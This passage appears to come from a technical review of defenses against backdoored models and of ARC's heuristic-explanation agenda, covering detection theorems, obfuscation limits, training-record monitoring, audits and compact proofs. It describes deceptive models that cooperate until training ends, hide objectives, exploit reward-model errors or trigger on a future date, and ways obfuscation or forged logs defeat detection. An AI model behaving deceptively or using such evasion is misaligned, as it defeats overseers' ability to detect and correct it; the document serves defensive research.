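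For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defense can guarantee is 1 minus a constant times dε, or 50% if that is higher. They show that some defense achieves at least 1 − 15dε and that none can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. The table applies these limits to a class with a VC dimension of one million.

| Largest share of inputs changed (ε) | Confidence some defense achieves | Confidence no defense can exceed |
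|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in a billion | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9985% | 99.99995% |

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to catch by random testing. If the attacker may change the function's output on one input in a million, and the class of functions can label some set of a million inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use those inputs and flip the label of one. Every labeling is equally plausible, so the altered function doesn't look odd. To change the output on a much smaller fraction of inputs, the attacker has to use a function that is unusual for its class.

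The defender collects the received function's outputs on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, trains a new model on them, and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The training set is small enough that it has at most a 20% chance of including any input the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's output on the suspicious input, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

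In the one-in-a-billion row, each new model needs 200 million inputs, and about 1,400 models are enough to make the risk from unlucky training sets negligible. The proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary inputs and misses on about 2% of triggers. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice. If one in a billion real inputs is a trigger, a service with a billion inputs a day could flag 10 million harmless ones for each trigger it catches.

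Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defense that, instead of training many models, draws one random function from those close to the one it was given. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but it may take less computation to approximate. They also see some hope that it could detect strange behavior already in the original function.

#### With limited computation

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning method, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class also has an efficient defense. Some classes have an efficient defense but can't be learned efficiently. One example is a class of functions that look random, except that each has one special input whose output someone has set by hand. Nobody can efficiently learn such a function from examples, but a defender who can read its description only has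 to check whether the suspicious input is the special one.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits has no efficient defense, given two assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is the program scrambling mentioned earlier, in which nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. Under these assumptions, a defender with limited time can do only negligibly better than guessing when the two functions disagree on just one input.

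A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. For example, circuits with 100-bit inputs and million-bit descriptions have a VC dimension of at most a million. If the backdoor changes the output on a single input, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of all inputs, the defender loses with probability at most about 10⁻²³. The circuit's description contains all the information the defender needs, but extracting it takes too long.

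Cryptographers have constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that it is still far from practical. There is also a large gap between the classes that people can learn and the circuits in the theorem. For example, nobody knows whether there is an efficient defense for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can learn these circuits, so a defense would need a method other than retraining.

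### Defenses that read the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it examines how the function computes its output on the suspicious input. Their best example uses decision trees. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches left or right depending on the bit's value, and outputs the 0 or 1 on the leaf at the end of the path. If the input bits are random, a leaf reached after reading k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs.

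The defense counts the questions and rejects the input if there are too many. If trees have up to 1,000 leaves and the defense rejects any input that lands on a leaf receiving at most one input in 100,000, the false alarm rate is at most 1%, because even 1,000 such leaves would together receive at most 1% of inputs.

The defense catches triggers because the original and backdoored trees give different outputs on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the trigger's leaf in the original tree receives a fraction p of inputs and its leaf in the backdoored tree receives a fraction q, at least a fraction p × q of all inputs must reach both. Suppose the attacker can change the tree's output on fewer than one input in 10 billion. Because the trigger is random, its original leaf receives more than one input in 100,000 at least 99% of the time. In those cases, its new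 leaf must receive less than one in 100,000, so the defender rejects the trigger.

This requires no test runs and takes only as long as evaluating the tree once. However, the argument requires uniformly random inputs and relies on the tree's leaves, which neural networks don't have.

#### Thomas Read's formula

A natural way to extend the idea to other circuits is to look at every gate and ask whether the values reaching it are unusual. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. For 41 input bits, the original function is x₄₀ AND x₄₁. The backdoored formula keeps a running signal s, which starts as x₁. For each bit xₖ from x₂ to x₄₀, it updates the signal by the rule

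new s = (old s OR (x₄₁ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ,

and it outputs the final value of s.

If x₄₁ is 1, the rule sets s to xₖ, so the formula ends with x₄₀, as the original function does. If x₄₁ is 0, s stays at 1 only as long as every bit is 1, so the formula outputs 1 when the first 40 bits are all 1, whereas the original function outputs 0. This is the only input, out of about 2.2 trillion, on which the two disagree.

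Examining each gate separately does not reveal this. Half the time x₄₁ is 1, and s then takes a new random value at every step. Each gate therefore receives each possible pair of values, including those it receives on the trigger, on at least one random input in eight. The trigger is unusual because s stays at 1 for 40 steps while x₄₁ is 0.

An equivalent formula is (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₄₀) OR (x₄₀ AND x₄₁). Its first half is 1 on only one input in 2⁴⁰, so the same gate-by-gate check would detect it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might rewrite formulas before checking them, but they don't have a general way to do this.

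The simplest heuristic estimator also fails on Read's formula. Suppose an output counts as harmful if it is 1 while x₄₁ is 0. The original function never produces a harmful output, and the backdoored formula produces one on one input in 2.2 trillion. The estimator, which multiplies means gate by gate, gives a harm rate of 1/8 for the original and about 1/10 for the backdoored formula. Both estimates are far too high, and they wrongly rank the original as more harmful.

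As with the parity circuit, a short explanation corrects both estimates. If the estimator handles the cases x₄₁ = 0 and x₄₁ = 1 separately, multiplication gives exactly 0 for the original formula and 2⁻⁴¹ for the backdoored one. In a large network, someone would first have to find the right way to split the cases.

### How far the theory applies to trained networks

The game is partly a model of deceptive alignment. The original function represents a model that really is cooperative, and the backdoored function represents one that cooperates until it concludes that training is over. The game's requirement that ε be small probably holds in this case. If the training set is about as large as the number of weights, and a deceptive model misbehaved on much more than one training input in d, ordinary training would encounter the behavior often enough to remove it. A deceptive model that survives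 training should therefore have a small ε, in which case a defender with unlimited computation wins.

But the voting defense depends on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it is still in training. The Alignment Research Center adds that if training produced a deceptive model once, training new models on its outputs may well produce more of them. These models could all respond to the trigger in the same way, so the vote would not reveal it. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model have a similar weakness, because a deceptive strategy may be fairly simple and general.

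The center considers mechanistic defenses more promising because they don't depend on relearning the model. A model that decides whether it is in training needs some internal mechanism to do so, and a defense might detect when that mechanism behaves unusually. The decision tree defense is one of very few known mechanistic defenses. Read's formula shows that the mechanism can look normal at every individual point.

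The impossibility theorem doesn't carry over directly either, because its attacker builds a precise cryptographic object that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that searching a trained network is hopeless. The search may still be hard, though, because people can't explain most of what trained networks compute, even when nobody has deliberately obfuscated them.

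*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can hide by poisoning training data. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples makes the model respond to the right triggers and ignore other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with equally many labeled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently.

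Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger rule that each depended on a secret. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This is good news about one kind of attacker, but it doesn't cover someone who edits the weights directly. It also assumes the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which an evaluator with only the finished weights usually lacks. For a deceptive model, such examples may never have existed, because the model could work out for itself when to misbehave.

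The attacker in the impossibility theorem also relies on a secret, a key used to build both functions. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the key could easily recognize the trigger. The finished weights hide the key, but someone who watched the network being built might have seen it.

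## Using the record of training to explain the network

Suppose an attacker multiplies two 1,024-bit primes and builds the product into a network's trigger check. Recovering the primes from the finished weights would require factoring a number the size of RSA-2048, which is currently infeasible. But anyone with a log of the attacker's work has both primes, because the log records them as the inputs to a single multiplication.

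The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to exploit this asymmetry by monitoring a network as it trains, recording each new structure that appears in the weights, and using that record to build an explanation for the estimator. ARC believes that estimates can't withstand an adversary without such monitoring, because a method that starts from the finished weights would also have to work on obfuscated ones.

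### An explanation that grows with the network

Training starts from random weights and makes many small adjustments to them, each using a new batch of data. ARC's proposed explaining procedure, or explainer, gets the same random seed as the training program, so it can follow every adjustment. The initial random weights shouldn't need an explanation, so the explainer only has to account for what each adjustment changed. An evaluator who gets only the finished weights has to work out all the changes at once.

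Explaining a network from the record of its training could take as much compute as a second training run, and the explanation of a model with a trillion parameters might be about as large as the model.

A much shorter description of the network often exists, but it may be useless for predicting the network's behavior. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, but predicting its behavior from them would mean repeating the training. The Alignment Research Center suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs that all produce the network, each longer than the last but faster to run.

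The explanation would not be readable. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The estimated chance of winning would fall in those games because the explanation would include the mechanisms by which trying leads to winning, though the estimator would never output the words "it isn't trying". Similarly, someone could ask for the probability that investigating an incident would turn up something terrible, and that estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt. This wouldn't help with a takeover that an investigation would miss.

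Christiano describes the plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### The no-coincidence principle

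The first bet is a version of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, as of early 2025, nobody had proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if they couldn't find a proof.

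One real example of this kind of apparent coincidence is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain this informally, but the proof they had in 2025 assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle doesn't cover every pattern. Someone who checks 1,000 possible patterns, each with a 1% chance of occurring by luck, should expect to find about ten. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is still very unlikely after accounting for all the places one could have looked.

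If a network does harm far more often than estimated, the principle implies that some structure is responsible and that an explanation could describe it.

#### A version for circuits

Eric Neyman gave a precise version of the principle in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). This version is about reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

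With n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would then expect about 1,024 of them to do so, and the chance that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general n, that chance is roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, which is an obvious reason. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason that fits in a reasonably short explanation. More exactly, there is an efficient program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit and an explanation and meets two conditions:

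- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore the explanation. Sampling can't easily settle whether a circuit has property P, since the circuit might violate P on only a tiny fraction of inputs.

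Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that violate property P. Consider a random circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Among inputs ending in n zeros, the scrambled part has only 2ⁿ possible settings, and each violates P with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits in this family that satisfy P, and if its only evidence is that the first n bits are unchanged, it will also accept the 63% that don't.

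Every circuit with the property must have an explanation that V accepts, but V only has to reject most random circuits without the property. An adversary could submit one that V wrongly accepts. So even if the conjecture is true, V's acceptance doesn't prove that a particular circuit has the property, and a similar verifier for "no input causes harm" would not certify a network from a hostile developer.

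Rejecting every circuit without the property would be far harder. For any formula, one can build a reversible circuit that passes its input through unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula, and flips the last n bits otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier that never made a mistake would therefore give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This would mean NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

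The 99% was chosen to avoid that problem. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* explores whether an extra assumption could bring the figure closer to 100%. Someone who replied to it doubted that anyone could easily show the conjecture to be equivalent to NP = coNP.

#### A version for neural networks

A similar conjecture about neural networks needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, because otherwise a pattern across many inputs might not be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when very wide networks behave this way. The activation function must be nonlinear, and its average over a standard normal distribution must be zero.

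ReLU fails this test because it is never negative. Subtracting its average, about 0.4, fixes this. The difference grows with depth. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula in the paper gives a correlation of about 0.90 after ten ordinary ReLU layers and about 0.05 after ten shifted ones. So if one input to a deep ReLU network had an all-negative output, many others would likely have one too.

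For networks that pass the test, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a different rare property, that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. They take no position on whether the resulting conjecture is true. Their analysis uses an approximation that ignores some effects of limited width, and for most activation functions it requires width to grow exponentially with depth. It also covers only random weights, so it provides a baseline for judging what is surprising but does not explain any trained network.

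#### What follows if it is false

ARC formulated the circuit conjecture in 2023. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in it as "at least partly load-bearing" for ARC's agenda, although ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. Neither version appears to have been settled by December 2026. ARC suspects that the circuit version, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by chance.

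The informal note *refuting NCP* predicts that the principle will hold for many compressible systems "for dumb reasons" but fail in general. ARC also thinks the formal conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason. For instance, a clever verifier could satisfy the conjecture by sampling, without reading any structure.

If the principle is false, some networks could do harm far more often than estimated, with no reasonably short explanation of why. More analysis wouldn't correct the estimate, because there would be no such explanation to give the estimator as input. Dunbar and Aaronson say that a false conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. ARC says that in that case it might lose faith that networks are explainable, and might change direction.

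Some uses of heuristic estimates would still work. Estimates for random networks don't need explanations, and ordinary training might rarely produce a network that can't be explained. But a claim covering any weights an adversary might choose would lose its main justification.

### Correct arguments that make the estimate worse

A correct argument can move an estimate away from the truth, as in the twin prime example. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator to avoid this.

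Suppose a quantity is A + B + C, and the default guess for each part is 0. The true values are 5, −3 and −2, so the default total of 0 happens to be right. Calculating A raises the estimate to 5, calculating B lowers it to 2, and calculating C brings it back to 0. Every calculation is correct, but anyone who stops after the first has a worse estimate than the default.

An adversary can choose where to stop, as in the earlier example with 10,000 contributions. Here, submitting only B and C gives −5.

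Building the explanation during training leaves much less room to choose arguments for their effect on the harm estimate. The explainer is a fixed procedure that follows the whole training run, and the matching sampling principle requires its explanation to work for many random contexts. This protection disappears if the developer tries several explainers and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, so the evaluator should commit to one explainer before seeing any results.

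### Explanations that nobody can check

A training program might try many random settings of the weights and keep the one that happens to perform best. The explainer can report that this setting performs well but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the report unverified.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that an explanation should report a chance deviation from the estimate only if training selected for it, because selection can make the deviation much larger than the estimator would predict. The estimator can find other chance deviations by running for longer.

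A small example shows what checking would require. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights and a million possible inputs, and that each setting of the weights produces outputs that look like a fresh set of coin flips. A typical setting outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, give or take 0.05 percentage points. Of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, the one that outputs 1 most often does so on about 51.9% of inputs.

Sampling 10,000 inputs would reveal most of that difference, since the typical error is 0.5 points. A mechanistic estimator could also run 10,000 inputs, but it can't assume that the rest are similar. It would count the other 990,000 as 50/50 and return about 50.02%. If the explanation includes the fact that these weights score highest of all the settings, the estimator can calculate 51.9% without running any inputs.

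The alternative is to multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of bits in the weights, which is 1,000. The estimator could then run the network on all million inputs and wouldn't need the statement.

Trusting the statement takes little computation, but a false statement can distort the estimate. If the explanation falsely listed the weights as the lowest of all the settings, the estimator would return 48.1% instead of 51.9%. The evaluator therefore has to run the explainer, or at least make sure that nobody replaced its output.

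### Evidence from audits and small networks

The best-known test of whether access to training helps investigators used people rather than an automated explainer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what to look for.

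All three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams also had the weights. The training data also included synthetic documents that described the reward models' errors in plain English. This made the task easier than it might be in practice, because such documents wouldn't exist for a model that developed a hidden objective on its own.

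Kaneko found that a defender with enough labeled examples can learn a poisoned model's trigger rule, which is a more general reason to want the training data. Neither result included an estimate of how often the model would misbehave.

ARC's *AlgZoo* tests whether people can explain trained networks well enough to produce such estimates. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied most take a list of numbers and return the position of the second largest.

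| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no estimate that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output is linear, then compared the coefficients in each region. This gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 after a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

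ARC also uses surprise accounting to measure how much an explanation depends on chance. Each check that had a 50% chance of coming out as it did adds one bit of surprise. The explanation of the smallest network needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients and 22 for two pairs of almost equal coefficients, for a total of 40. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied. Training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits is plausible.

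The same approach fails for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the network with 432 parameters, ARC found that five of the 16 neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

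People did this work largely by hand on finished weights, so it provides little evidence about whether a training record would help. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC can't yet produce the explanations it wants even for the simplest networks. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Doubts about finding explanations

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. He put the chance that the full plan works at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%.

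He worries most about facts that a network simply learned from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explainer has to accept some facts like this without explanation. But it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, and so miss a model that behaves well only to pass tests.

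According to ARC in 2026, an explainer may take facts about the data as given, but never facts about the network's own computation. It should also prefer simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack". A full description of when a particular model behaves well, by contrast, is about as complicated as the model.

This is a clearer rule than ARC had before, but it may not be enough. Training already favors simple solutions in some sense, but that doesn't rule out a deceptive model. The explainer would need to uncover the deception even if explaining it didn't help predict the model's performance on the training data.

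Matolcsi also doubted that an explainer would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explainer that looks for the deepest account could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything dangerous. ARC now plans for the explanation to cover all the structure that the model learned, and for the estimator to handle the remaining detail by running for longer. ARC would then no longer have to choose which behaviors to explain, but the explainer would have much more to explain.

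The no-coincidence principle may fail even in pure mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture is a simple statement about grids filled with 1s and −1s, and most mathematicians believe it. ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic reason why it should be true and couldn't find one. If the principle is right, either the conjecture is false or there is a simple reason that no one has found.

### Missing and hostile records

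The method needs a record that goes back to the start of training. Developers often continue training a model they built earlier, and they may not have kept everything needed to reconstruct the first run. As Matolcsi understood it, a gap in the record could be fatal to ARC's plan, and a developer might have to train a new model from scratch.

A record can also be accurate but start too late. An attacker could build an obfuscated network in private, load it as the starting weights, and then carry out a short training run and log it accurately. To prevent this, the evaluator must require random starting weights from a seed that the attacker didn't choose.

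With poisoned data, by contrast, the harmful structure does form during the recorded run, so an explainer that worked for every training procedure would capture it. But the estimate also depends on how often the trigger will appear in use, which the poisoned data may misrepresent. If the training examples are another model's outputs, the record also omits how that model came to produce them.

The log of one training run also doesn't record how the developer chose that run. Picking one of 1,000 runs adds only about ten bits of selection, which is small compared with what training does to the weights. The choice still matters if the developer picked the run for its low harm estimate, so the evaluator should also ask for the discarded runs.

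A hostile developer might forge the training log, and a single false step is enough to swap in different weights. In a run of a million steps, rechecking 10,000 at random has a 1% chance of catching that step, unless the jump in the weights is large enough to notice. Repeating the whole run from the agreed seed and data would catch it, provided the computation is exactly reproducible, and the explainer could work alongside the repeat. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the original run, the repeat and the explanation together use about as much as three training runs.

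## Comparing the estimate with a sample and with a proof

A developer without a trustworthy training record can still offer random tests or a mathematical proof as evidence about a harm rate. An adversary who chose the weights is much less able to undermine either of these than a heuristic estimate, but both are more limited in what they can show.

### Random tests

Suppose a model does harm with probability p on each input drawn from D. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives

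p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 10,000 clean tests support a harm rate of at most 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A single harmful output among the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. Supporting a rate of one in a trillion would take three trillion clean tests.

The calculation uses no facts about the network, so it holds for any weights, even if an adversary chose them knowing D and the number of tests. If the tester draws the inputs after the weights are final, a model with a harm rate above 3 in 10,000 has less than a 5% chance of passing.

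The adversary can instead submit a model whose harm rate is below the limit. A model that does harm on one input in 100,000 passes 10,000 tests about 90% of the time, then causes about 10,000 harmful outputs in a billion uses. The adversary can also submit many models. Out of 100 models with a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, about five will pass the same tests, so the tester has to count the failed submissions too. To keep the overall risk of a wrong verdict at 5% across 100 submissions, the tester has to quote a limit of 7.6 in 10,000.

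The most serious weakness is that the limit applies only to D, and only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. A model that misbehaves only once the date reaches 2032 can pass any number of tests set in 2026. Importance sampling can reach rarer events than plain sampling, but it has to find inputs that come close to triggering them.

### Proofs about small transformers

A compact proof bounds a network's performance with less work than checking every input, usually by using some understanding of the network's internals. The main demonstration is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), who trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each item in the list gets.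 The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible lists. This took about a minute, according to Filan's interview with Gross (2025, *40*). Each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64, so at the same speed, lists of ten numbers would take about 130,000 years.

Gross and colleagues found a shortcut by working out how the models get their answers. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it gives weight to, so the model usually outputs the largest number. In the list (12, 50, 7, 31), the 31 needs separate treatment because the model reads off its answer at the last position. The researchers proved that if the model answers 50 on simpler lists such as (12, 50, 12, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31), it must also answer 50 on the original. They therefore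 only had to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The work then grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, even for longer lists.

They wrote 102 proof strategies in all, most of them attempts to do better than this cubic proof. The table gives average results for the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
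|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| One of the weakest sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.0003% |

#### Why shorter proofs give weaker bounds

A proof must allow for the worst possible behavior of any part of the network it doesn't cover. Suppose two parts both depend on the last number in the list. One contributes +5 if that number is odd and −5 if it is even, and the other does the reverse, so their sum is always 0. Bounding each part separately saves time, but the proof must then allow for −5 from both, or −10 in total, even though this can't happen because no number is both odd and even.

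One remedy is to move what the two parts have in common into a single term before bounding them. This raised the accuracy that the best sub-cubic proof could guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. It works only when the researchers know what the parts share.

Small errors with no visible pattern are harder to bound. The attention scores in these models follow one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so the remainder hardly matters. However, that pattern comes from multiplying several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across layers.

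#### What an adversary can do to a proof

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a written argument that the bound is valid for any weights a network of this design could have. An adversary therefore can't choose weights that make the program overstate the accuracy, though they may be able to make the bound too weak to use. The evaluator also doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, whereas they would have to trust whoever wrote an explanation for a heuristic estimator. They do have to check the written argument, which in 2025 had not been formalized in a proof assistant.

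The guarantee is still an average over inputs, so a model with a proved accuracy of 95.3% could fail every time on a particular list. Ruling out even one bad list among 16.8 million would require a proved accuracy above 99.999994%. Gross told Filan that the same strategy can in principle prove that no bad input exists, because it already bounds the worst case within each group of inputs, but that the results might be much weaker.

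Even on these tiny models, the results are discouraging for bounding the rate of rare harm. The cubic proof shows that the error rate is at most 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. About 64 random tests without an error would support the same bound at 95% confidence.

### Larger models

Researchers have extended compact proofs to a few other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that combine two rearrangements of a few objects into one. As with the earlier models, a better explanation of the network led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

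Writing each proof by hand is slow, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate one from a crosscoder, a second network that re-expresses the signals in every layer as a combination of a few features. The proof analyzes each feature separately, then bounds the error from features that interact. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this gave a meaningful bound within a single layer but none for the whole model. Errors from one layer feed into the next, where they can grow. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000.

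By default, a heuristic estimator ignores dependence of the kind that spoils this bound, namely interactions. The paper also reports early evidence of significant interactions in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave on a trigger. The terms that are hardest to bound may therefore be the ones an evaluator most needs to examine.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with bigger models by proving much less about them. For GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), they certified statements such as "this attention head gives the most weight to the same word even if every word's internal representation shifts slightly". The certificates can reveal real differences between heads. Earlier research had given two heads the same role, but under small shifts the method could certify one on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt.

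However, the largest shifts tested were about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest word substitution, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Beyond the first layer, the certificates also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. Someone who chose the weights might be able to make that estimate misleadingly small. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

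*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) suggests building networks so that a program can check claims about their circuits, after attempts to extract checkable circuits from ordinary networks failed. This approach may suit a cooperative developer, but it doesn't help an evaluator who receives a network built in the usual way. By December 2026, none of this work had produced a useful proved bound on how often a whole language model fails across its normal range of inputs.

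### Harmless networks without short proofs

Some harmless networks probably have no short proof that they are harmless. A single harmful input proves that a network can do harm, and anyone can check it by running the network. There is no equally simple way to prove that no harmful input exists.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a similar gap in route planning. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone could check its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004, and the computation would have taken a single processor about 85 years.

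The general argument again uses the model that does harm exactly on the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. This model is harmless if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. So if every harmless model had a proof of harmlessness that was quick to check and at most polynomial in the size of the model, every unsatisfiable formula would have a similarly short and quickly checked proof that it is unsatisfiable.

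NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Recognizing unsatisfiable formulas is one of the hardest problems in coNP, so if every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof of unsatisfiability, the "yes" answers to every problem in coNP would have short proofs too. That would mean NP = coNP, which is doubtful and which also followed from assuming a verifier that never makes a mistake.

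Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and doing so would also prove P ≠ NP. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't provide short proofs of unsatisfiability, because its running time, roughly exp(n/√log n) according to Aaronson (2026), is still far more than polynomial.

The argument applies only to a method that must succeed on every harmless network. A particular network may well have a short proof, and the argument doesn't rule out proofs of looser claims, such as a harm rate below 1%. But even where a proof exists, finding it may be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues consider a circuit that always outputs 1, scrambled so well that nobody can distinguish it from a scrambled circuit that outputs 0 on a single hidden input. A quick method for finding proofs would distinguish them, because only the first can be proved to always output 1. Failing to find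 a proof is therefore weak evidence that a network is dangerous.

### What the estimate gains by giving up the guarantee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work by Gross and colleagues but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that don't affect the network's behavior. For example, if a curve-detecting neuron in an image network feeds a later curve-detecting neuron, proving that the later one responds to curves requires showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. A heuristic explanation assumes this until someone points out a neuron that does.

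ARC tested this approach on the same transformers that pick the largest number. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the error terms instead of using their worst-case values. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong when an adversary lines up the signs of many small terms, as in the earlier example with cumulants. Suppose a network's output includes 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Without information about the signs, a heuristic estimator returns 0 for their sum, while a proof can only show that the sum is between −100 and 100. On an ordinary network, the estimate is nearly right and the proof's bound is too loose to be useful. If an adversary makes all the signs positive, the sum is 100, which is still within the proof's bound but far from the estimate.

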